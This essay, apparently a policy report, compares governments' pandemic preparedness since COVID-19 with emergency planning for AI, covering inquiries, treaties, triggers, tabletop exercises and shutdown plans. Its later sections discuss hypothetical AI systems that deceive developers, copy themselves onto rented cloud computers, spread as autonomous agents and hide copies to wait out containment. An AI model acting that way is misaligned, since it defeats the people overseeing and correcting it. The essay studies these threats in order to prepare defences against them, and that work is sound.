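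The binding measures have so far been either slow or short-lived. The EU's rules look durable but took 44 months to become enforceable, while the June export controls took days to impose and lasted eighteen days. During the pandemic, governments improved partly by retaining what they learned in one wave for the next. The testing institutes do this for AI, and a shared way of scoring jailbreaks might too. But US law has no AI equivalent of the restrictions that British ministers could bring back when Omicron appeared.

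All of this rests on about ten responses to four or five warnings, and the responses are not independent. Most involve the same few companies, and one American administration made nearly all the federal decisions of 2026. It is also hard to tell which warning caused which response, as with the August framework.

More importantly, no AI failure has yet killed large numbers of people, and a mild response to a mild warning may be proportionate. European governments did far more in March 2020 than their actions up to mid-February had suggested they would. The AI record could be misleading in the same way, and only a much worse incident would show whether governments that now prefer promises would start to compel companies. Smaller tests will come sooner, starting with whether all six companies have hired their auditors by 31 December.

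## Official inquiries and laws: what governments drew from the pandemic

A government that handles one disaster badly may still prepare better for the next, as South Korea did after MERS. Nobody knows what governments would learn from an AI disaster, but they have had several years to learn from COVID-19 and have held inquiries, passed laws and adopted a treaty. An AI failure that did less harm than the pandemic would probably give them less reason to prepare, so they would likely do less about AI than they have done about pandemics since COVID-19.

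### Britain's plan for influenza

In her first report, published in July 2024, Hallett examined how ready the UK was in early 2020 and concluded that the government had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported her view that better planning might have avoided some of the financial cost and human toll, which included more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023.

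The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners thought nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they planned mainly for treating the sick and coping with the deaths. They made no serious plans for mass testing or a compulsory lockdown, and officials largely abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

Planners had good reason to expect another influenza pandemic, since flu viruses had caused those of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But criticism of their choice doesn't depend on hindsight, because the government's own exercises had exposed the gaps before COVID-19. In February 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS and asked for more work on quarantine and contact tracing, but little came of it. A larger influenza exercise that October led to 22 recommendations. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of them, partly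 because preparing for a no-deal Brexit had occupied so many staff.

The deeper mistake was to build the whole plan around one scenario, influenza, and AI policy could easily repeat it. The American executive order of June 2026 selects models for early review only by their hacking skills. Hacking is a sensible place to start because officials have already seen the danger, as they had with influenza. But a model with modest hacking skills might still help someone make a biological weapon, and the order would not select it for early review.

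### What British ministers accepted

Hallett made ten recommendations about what she calls whole-system emergencies, meaning those that affect every part of government and society. They appear in full in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. In its formal response, the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with them but departed from several of the most important:

| What the inquiry wanted | What the government answered in January 2025 |
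|---|---|
| One ministerial committee, with the prime minister or deputy in the chair | A committee since July 2024, with a less senior minister in the chair |
| The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, to take charge from individual departments | A larger role for the Cabinet Office, but "lead" departments stay |
| Less reliance on single worst-case scenarios | Departments must consider several, but a worst case remains the benchmark |
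| One UK-wide strategy for whole-system emergencies | No, because it would be "unwieldy" |
| Research projects ready to start when a pandemic begins | Yes, including "hibernated" study plans |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | One planned for 2025, and a large national exercise on some emergency every year |
| An independent body, with a basis in law, to assess the country's readiness | No commitment to create one |

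Hallett had called the last of these the most important of the ten (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*), and she wanted a temporary version within a year. The Scottish Government's January progress update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), records that Scotland's own action depended on what the UK Government decided, and that Scottish officials took part in a pilot in December 2025. Such a body would publish ministers' failings before a disaster instead of after one, which gives them an obvious reason to avoid it but is also the best argument for having it. Britain's exercises in 2016 found real problems, but the country lacked someone outside government with the standing to ask every year whether anybody had fixed them.

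Ministers defended the system of lead departments by arguing that the people who deal with a subject every day understand it best. That is reasonable, but before 2020 the system left pandemic planning mostly to the health department, and nobody planned properly for closing schools. A serious AI failure might hit hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and the department that knows most about AI has no authority over most of them.

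Some of the improvements are substantial. At the start of the pandemic, officials often collected data by hand. The National Situation Centre, which the government set up in 2021, has located or taken in more than 700 data sets and can produce analysis at short notice for over 85 percent of the risks in the national assessment. The large pandemic exercise went ahead in autumn 2025. Because an exercise is useful only if somebody acts on the results, Hallett also asked governments to publish the findings of every exercise within three months and an action plan within six.

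The data centre would probably be less helpful in an AI emergency. The state runs hospitals and death registers or receives their data, but the most useful information about a misbehaving AI system is on a company's computers, often in another country. Ministers would need to already have the right to see it when the emergency began.

In her second report, Hallett asked the government to review whether the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 could be used until Parliament passes a law for the particular emergency. The Act lets ministers make temporary rules quickly, though they did not use it during COVID-19. She also wanted Parliament to approve most emergency rules before they take effect. Under her proposals, rules that skip this step would normally expire within about two months, and ministers would report to Parliament every two months on how they are using their powers. Conditions like these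 would meet much of Roger Bate's objection to emergency powers.

### Earlier advice, and where AI stands on the risk register

Ministers had received much of this advice three years earlier. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, which called for a chief risk officer in government, an outside institute to check the government's work on extreme risks, and regular use of red teams, groups assigned to find faults in a plan. That December a House of Lords committee report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, and much less secrecy about what the government expected to go wrong. The government instead appointed a Head of Resilience, a Cabinet Office official who coordinates departments but doesn't take over their responsibilities.

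Both reports used the pandemic to make an argument about other dangers. A pandemic had been at or near the top of the official list of risks for years, and the country was still unprepared, so listing a danger doesn't amount to preparing for it. This reasoning applies well to AI because it depends on how governments treat unlikely disasters, not on any similarity between AI and a virus.

*Future Proof* also made specific proposals on AI, seventeen months before ChatGPT was released. They included hiring more technical experts, tracking the progress of AI research and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Britain has since made much progress on the first two through its AI Security Institute, but it created the institute only after ChatGPT had alarmed people. Having the proposals ready may have helped, but it's hard to know how much because many people were suggesting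 similar things by 2023.

The August 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified risk assessment, described AI as a "chronic" risk. Officials have since created a separate process for assessing chronic risks. The government defines these as continuous problems that wear down society or the economy, such as climate change or antibiotic resistance, while acute risks are emergencies, such as floods or pandemics. The distinction matters because the most serious acute risks get detailed response plans. These plans set out who makes decisions and include triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance for taking a specific action, such as moving control to the centre of government.

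The chronic category fits lost jobs and misinformation reasonably well, but not loss of control or a large cyberattack by AI agents, although the register covers cyberattacks in general as an acute risk. A danger that grows several-fold in a year could move from chronic to acute faster than officials normally rewrite their plans. The classified assessment looks two to five years ahead, which is a long time at the pace METR has measured. Officials now update the assessment several times a year, which should help if the updates lead to plans.

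### An American law on human extinction

The US Congress went further than Parliament by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, as part of the annual defence bill. According to the text quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction and a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. Congress named AI as one of the dangers to study, along with severe pandemics, natural or man-made.

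The Act ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks, looking 30 years ahead. It also required them to write a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and to hold an exercise to test it. British advisers had wanted something similar, but the Act made it a legal duty for American officials.

The agencies gave the assessment to a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation. RAND (2024) covered AI and pandemics alongside nuclear war, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It judged that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the following decade.

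The other five hazards on this list are recognisable events, while RAND treated AI largely as something that could make other disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics, more likely or worse. It also considered whether AI could disrupt governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people with little control over their own future. Looking at how AI could worsen other disasters is a sensible way to compare it with a pandemic, because it avoids treating the two as rival dangers. A country that can detect a new disease early and make vaccines quickly is safer from both natural and AI-designed viruses, but these measures do nothing about an AI system that deceives its developers.

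The evidence is also much stronger for some of the six dangers than for others. Geologists can use the rocks left by past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, and epidemiologists have centuries of outbreaks to study. AI has no such record, so any estimate of its risk rests mostly on the judgement of experts who disagree. Putting all six in one assessment helps officials compare them, but it can make the AI estimate look firmer than it is.

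The Act's timetable was designed for dangers that change more slowly than AI. The first assessment was due within a year of the Act, and RAND's came out in October 2024, about ten months late. After that, the Act requires a new one only every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes but far too seldom for AI. RAND published its report before AI agents could work for a day on their own, so anyone planning from it today would be relying on a description of much weaker technology.

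### A treaty that no country can sign yet

WHO's member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and they adopted it on 20 May 2025. The United States took no part in the final negotiations because President Trump had begun withdrawing the country from WHO that January.

Once the WHO Pandemic Agreement is in force, it will oblige countries to write national pandemic plans, watch for new diseases and regularly check their own readiness. The text qualifies many of these duties with phrases such as "subject to the availability of resources" (WHO, 2025), so a government could do little and still claim to comply. The Agreement also gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or compulsory vaccination (Building Better Healthcare, *World Health Assembly adopts landmark pandemic agreement*). Countries would probably not have accepted the Agreement otherwise.

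The firmest promise is that, in a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that join the scheme would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and drugs they produce. They would donate at least 10 percent of their production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. In return, manufacturers would get samples and genetic data from countries that find dangerous pathogens.

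Countries have not finished the annex that covers that exchange, and nobody can sign the Agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced that talks would continue for up to another year. Nine rounds of negotiation had ended without agreement by mid-November, although News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quoted the Brazilian co-chair as seeing considerable progress. More rounds will follow between January and March, and the new deadline is May 2027. Once the annex is adopted, the Agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

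The dispute is mostly about trust. African countries insist that sharing pathogens and sharing the resulting medicines must be treated as equally important (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). They remember waiting for COVID-19 vaccines while rich countries bought up the supply. Under their proposal, samples and data would remain with the countries or regions that collected them, and companies would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Some other participants think companies could obtain the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it.

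*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has urged them to settle for a system that works and improve it with experience. His argument is better, because countries can't learn from using a treaty that isn't in force. If another pandemic begins before then, they will have only the Assembly's request to follow the relevant parts voluntarily.

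If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, countries will be able to start signing the treaty more than seven years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency. That is longer than every deadline in the worked example that uses one of METR's doubling times. The treaty also covers a danger that every country had just experienced, and countries negotiated it through an existing organisation. An AI agreement would have neither advantage, and it might run into a similar quarrel. Countries without leading AI companies would want something in return for accepting inspections or reporting incidents, perhaps access to the best systems or help defending against them.

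### How quickly preparedness fades

The clearest example of decline is the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Congress created it in 2022 because of mistakes in the response to COVID-19, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*. The office opened in the summer of 2023 to coordinate the many agencies that deal with outbreaks, and its staff wrote a response playbook.

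NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* put the White House pandemic office's staff at 15 at its peak in 2024, while Goodman said about 20. According to Think Global Health, everyone had left by the end of June 2025, even though the law requires the president to maintain the office. It stayed empty for about a year, until the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead it in July 2026. A biosecurity specialist joined the National Security Council at about the same time. By then the United States had been through a record measles outbreak, and Ebola was spreading fast in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

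The White House said several of its councils were handling the work together. That may be partly true, and one office's headcount is only a rough measure of a country's readiness. But former officials told NOTUS that the lack of staff had consequences. Trump's May 2025 order halting federal money for gain-of-function research gave officials up to 180 days to write new rules for scientists. More than a year later, officials had not released the rules, and one former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

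In August 2025 the US health department also announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The quick development of COVID-19 vaccines depended on earlier research of this kind, so the cut may slow the response to the next pandemic more than the empty office does. Britain, by contrast, allocated £460 million to pandemic preparedness and health protection in its autumn 2024 budget. That spending may not last, but it shows that preparedness funding doesn't have to fall after a pandemic.

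Before COVID-19, the American and British governments both got rid of groups meant to prepare for such emergencies. The White House had a global health security team after the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, but the first Trump administration disbanded it in 2018. The British government had a ministerial committee on threats and hazards, which last met in 2017, and abolished it in July 2019, about half a year before the pandemic. In each case, the people in charge needed staff or time for something more urgent, or didn't value what their predecessors had built, and others had little reason to object while there was no pandemic.

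A law requiring an office to exist evidently isn't enough to protect it. The American institute that tests AI models, now called CAISI, survived Trump's return to office in January 2025 without such a law. One likely reason is that it did regular work that companies and other officials wanted, while the pandemic office mostly prepared for emergencies and coordinated other people. This suggests that any emergency team for AI should also have regular work in ordinary times, such as testing new models or investigating small incidents.

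Warnings from AI may also come more often than pandemics do. Since the spring of 2026 there has been a new warning every few months, which could keep officials more interested than they are during a quiet decade between outbreaks. But frequent incidents can also take up the time of people who should be planning for a larger one, as Brexit did with Britain's pandemic planners.

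## Emergency plans for AI modelled on pandemic preparedness

Researchers have been writing emergency plans for AI since at least 2024, and many of the plans borrow from public health. No government has used one in a real AI emergency, and the evidence for them comes mostly from small studies and from role-playing exercises that last a few hours. When the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it improvised with export controls. Planners also have to prepare for loss of control over AI, which nobody has seen. Bengio and colleagues think it could require substantial preparation, even though its likelihood, nature and timing are unclear.

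### What Washington could detect in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies. In one, a company loses control of a system that is speeding up its own development. In another, a foreign power steals a powerful model. In the third, people bypass the safeguards of a published model and use it to develop biological weapons.

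In the loss-of-control scenario, the company's own researchers see the danger first. Some are alarmed, but they don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Government testers can examine the model only if the company lets them. The study therefore recommended regular interviews with staff at the top three to five developers, a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Health officials similarly ask doctors about unusual illnesses before deaths appear in the statistics.

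Within 48 hours of detecting danger from an AI system, the government would halt the system's development, bring experts together and secure the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can copy and run it. Forty-eight hours is very little time if the government must first find the legal power to act.

The study relied on reports that President Biden's executive order required from developers. President Trump has since revoked the order, though California's reporting law has filled part of the gap. The study also cited the White House pandemic office as an example of federal preparedness, but the last of the office's staff left a year later.

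### From scenarios to abilities

Most official planning ranks dangers by how likely and how harmful they are, then prepares for those at the top. This works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood, and Britain's influenza plan showed what can happen when the expected disaster doesn't come. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a method from defence and homeland security instead. Planners imagine many different emergencies and look for the abilities that a government would need in most of them, or in the worst of them. (The paper calls these "capabilities", but they belong to governments, not AI systems.)

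One of its examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The method would treat this case roughly as follows, although the details of the timing and the scores are only an illustration:

1. Planners describe the scenario by three yes-or-no features. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm is tangible and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. They then look for scenarios with the other seven combinations, so that they don't plan for this one alone.
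2. They list what a government might do, pairing each action with a target. One such pair is cutting off the computing power that the escaped model uses.
3. They go through the scenario in time order to find the first moment when the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know about the problem and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. If the cloud company notices the model only on the third day, a shutdown on the first day doesn't count.
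4. They judge how much the action would help, whether anything could replace it, what harm it would do to others and whether a competent government could manage it in time without special preparation. Shutting down the computers on day three might end the incident, and nothing else might do so. Other customers would lose service. A government with no power to order the shutdown, and no contact at the company, would probably be too late.
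5. They choose a rule for deciding what to prepare. A cautious government might choose actions that help in many scenarios and rarely do serious harm, while another might prepare only for the very worst cases.

In this example, the government would learn that it needs to obtain the legal power and find out whom to call at each cloud company, which is more useful than an entry in a risk register.

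The researchers listed 65 abilities and collected just under 30 scenarios, covering loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In a pilot, they rated only 13 of the abilities and judged that a government would generally have to prepare 12 of them in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for seizures of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing health and security agencies can do part of the work.

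In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28 percent. Governments had much more room for error with COVID-19. A country that kept its schools open could limit gatherings more strictly instead, and each measure reduced transmission even without the others.

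The result is fragile, however, and Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold the numbers strongly. They did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgement, and deliberately preferred severe scenarios. Calling an action indispensable also leaves no room for partial success, such as a slow shutdown that still prevents half the damage.

Their more robust finding is that getting institutions to work together, at home and abroad, ranked near the top under almost every rule. They recommend naming a lead agency for each type of crisis now, which costs little. But when they counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use qualified in 32 percent, more than any other action. A government that only improved its coordination might still be unable to stop an AI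 system.

### What the plans borrow

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks to WHO quickly so that every government learns of a danger at about the same time. The paper proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, power companies and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

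Filing planned responses in advance addresses a weakness that the pandemic exposed in the health rules. If governments had already done so when WHO raised its alarm in January 2020, others could at least have asked why they weren't carrying out their plans. Mengesha argues that other fields developed such arrangements through decades of practice, and that this may not be possible for AI because failures could become more severe while the time to respond gets shorter.

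Companies have little reason to file a plan that restricts them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests rewards, such as access to public computing power, and bonds that a company would lose if it ignored the trigger in its own plan. Without such incentives, companies may not keep their promises. The paper reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that the problem required collective action.

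China has gone furthest in placing AI within an existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides every emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Official guidance from September 2025 applies these phases to generative AI and sets four severity levels for incidents. Separately, a Shanghai laboratory has proposed "yellow lines", which trigger extra precautions when a model approaches a dangerous capability, and "red lines", which can halt its development or release.

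Much of this is voluntary, and China's binding AI rules deal mainly with content and security rather than catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require published safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks. They compare these measures to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, so their proposals are stronger on prevention than on how officials would respond once a system was out of control.

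*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws more on nuclear strategy and financial markets than on medicine. It distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, from cases in which a system works against its controllers. It proposes handling accidents with automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. Against a hostile system, officials would take deliberate steps and keep them in place until they were sure they had removed the threat.

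The responses come in three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 can shut down groups of data centres and parts of the internet. Class 2 cuts off power and other essential services. It would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so the paper reserves it for situations where the alternative is losing control permanently.

Containing a hostile system wouldn't be enough, because hidden copies could start up again when the networks came back. Countries had a similar problem in 2020, when infections rose after they reopened, but a hostile system, unlike the virus, could wait for the restrictions to end. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out how anyone would detect or confirm the loss of control. That is a serious omission, because the plan's last step does so much damage and even an automatic circuit breaker needs some signal to set it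 off.

| Public health tool | Equivalent for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Interviews with developers' staff; cloud companies watching for models that copy themselves | Mostly proposals |
| Incident reporting | In California, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; in the EU's code of practice, within two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | California's law is in force; the EU code is one way to comply with binding rules |
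| Alert levels | China's four levels of severity; Gruetzemacher's three classes | Non-binding guidance; a proposal |
| Stocks | Reserves of food and medicine, backup power, secure communications | Proposals, though some exist for other emergencies |
| Exercises | Simulated cyberattacks, escaped AI agents and AI-designed viruses | Several held, mostly small |

Reporting is the most advanced of these, but a report is useful only if the agency that receives it can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the new laws leave what the agency can do largely unspecified.

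### What went wrong in the exercises

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI exercise with industry in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise, including officials from Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. CISA didn't disclose the scenario, so outsiders can learn little from the exercise.

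RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour role-playing sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading around the world.

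The participants' first difficulty was that they didn't know who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped, they needed China's help to contain it, and they couldn't easily do both. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, didn't know which infrastructure was most exposed, and had no plan for finding and stopping the affected systems. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have reached. These are good candidates for preparation because officials could take them before establishing who was responsible.

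*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes similar trouble in a more conventional crisis. In sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, the participants played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent their time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting a failure of their own. Then a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost its influence over the first developer.

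These exercises are good at revealing unanswered questions. They are weaker evidence about solutions, because the designers choose the crisis and the participants only say what they would like to have. Nobody has shown that a group with a plan does better than one without. RAND could test this fairly cheaply by giving agreed thresholds to half the groups in the same scenario. Governments also have to act on the findings, which Britain mostly didn't do after its 2016 exercises.

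Other preparations serve narrower purposes. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. AI companies have also been planning for the aftermath of a disaster, including public anger, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

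### Deciding in advance when to act

The European officials had no agreed trigger for action. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi explains how such a trigger worked. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. If the virus was spreading between people, the United States would need to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once.

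Panjabi's team had already agreed to look for sustained spread from person to person. They checked records from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and advised against alerting the president. The agreed trigger prevented a false alarm and would have made a real one harder to dismiss.

He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, where he thinks the important barrier is between knowing how to make a pathogen and actually making it in a laboratory. He proposes three signs that this barrier is weakening, each with a measure to go with it:

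| Sign | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent experts test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for AI systems that design biological material |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of desktop DNA machines |

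The signs are well chosen, because none of them is triggered merely by a chatbot answering an alarming question. But most of the measures are things governments should do beforehand, and some are ways of detecting the signs. Watermarks can help trace a dangerous DNA order, but people would still need to know what to do that day. A full trigger would also specify who acts and how quickly. For example, the supplier might have to hold the order and call a named agency within an hour, and the agency might then have a day to find the customer and warn other suppliers.

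Writing down such details is tedious, and people will disagree about them, but it is better to have those disagreements before the order arrives. Panjabi says Bill Gates was right to warn that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold in 2026, and that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen once it was crossed.

### When the threat keeps growing

Panjabi's trigger for bird flu, sustained spread between humans, could stay the same for decades because it will mean much the same thing in the next outbreak. But a trigger based on an AI test score can go out of date in months. Models may learn to recognise the test, or a cheaper method may produce the same dangerous skill in a system nobody thought to examine.

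If the danger is growing, the trigger also has to come early. Suppose a response takes L months to work after the trigger, and the worst possible harm doubles every d months. The harm then grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the response takes effect, so the trigger has to be set at the level society can tolerate divided by that factor. If d is 3.6 months, as in the earlier worked example, the trigger has to be at half the tolerable level for a response that takes 3.6 months, about a tenth for one that takes a year, and about a hundredth for one that takes two years.

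Such early triggers would cause many false alarms, which companies and the public would soon resent. Governments can reduce the problem by making the response faster, with legal powers and contacts ready in advance. They can also give each trigger an expiry date, so that somebody has to review it every few months. When tests can't rule out that a threshold has been crossed, governments can treat it as crossed. Triggers based on events, such as a suspicious DNA order, should stay useful for longer than those based on test scores, but they go off later, so it makes sense to have both.

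The AI equivalent of a vaccine is harder to identify. New Zealand closed its borders, which gained it time until a vaccine arrived. Shutting down networks would also gain time in an emergency involving a hostile AI system, but nobody knows what would then end the emergency. Gruetzemacher discusses a suggestion that other AI systems could hunt down the hostile one, but this is hypothetical and would mean giving those systems a great deal of freedom. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since a software fix can protect millions of computers once somebody has written it.

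Most of what governments can prepare is modest: clean backups, manual controls for power and water, and enough food and medicine to last through a shutdown. These measures wouldn't defeat an AI system, but they would make a shutdown less harmful, so officials might be willing to order one before it was too late. Researchers could also do more now to work out how to confirm that a contained system is gone, because that work would be very hard to begin during an emergency.

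Recall loses the most effectiveness once people have downloaded a model's weights. Health officials can isolate a patient, and a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but a downloaded model cannot, as Wasil and colleagues put it, be "unreleased". Preparation therefore has to happen mostly before release, through testing, better protection against theft and giving defenders access first. Plans also need a second stage in case these measures fail. Cloud companies could still refuse to run a dangerous model, and DNA suppliers could still refuse an order, but neither would stop someone who already had enough computers and the necessary materials.

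### Preparing for the next pandemic anyway

In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that governments can use ordinary pandemic preparedness to address one AI risk, that AI may help people make pathogens, without inventing an equivalent for AI. He says AI may help because it can guide people through each problem as it comes up, which a manual can't do. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Nobody knows whether the researchers meant to build any, or how many cases Anthropic missed.

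Tabarrok recommends testing sewage for pathogens, developing libraries of vaccines in advance and planning trials in which volunteers agree to be infected, to speed up vaccine testing. He also wants a standing pandemic fund and public tripwires. He expects politicians to be slow and short-sighted, so he prefers measures that are fairly cheap and need little continued attention. The decline of the White House pandemic office suggests he is right to plan for neglect, although sewage testing could also lose its funding.

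RAND's exercises support his priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, who responded to a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their most important need.

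This is the most convincing of the proposals because it relies least on guesses about AI. Health agencies have used many of these tools against real diseases, and the tools will be worth having even if no one ever uses AI to make a pathogen. They have limits against a deliberate attack, because someone could design a virus to evade the vaccines in the library, or release several viruses in different cities at once. Good masks, spare vaccine factories and sewage tests that look for any unfamiliar genetic material would work better against such an attack than a stock of vaccines against the viruses that planners expect.
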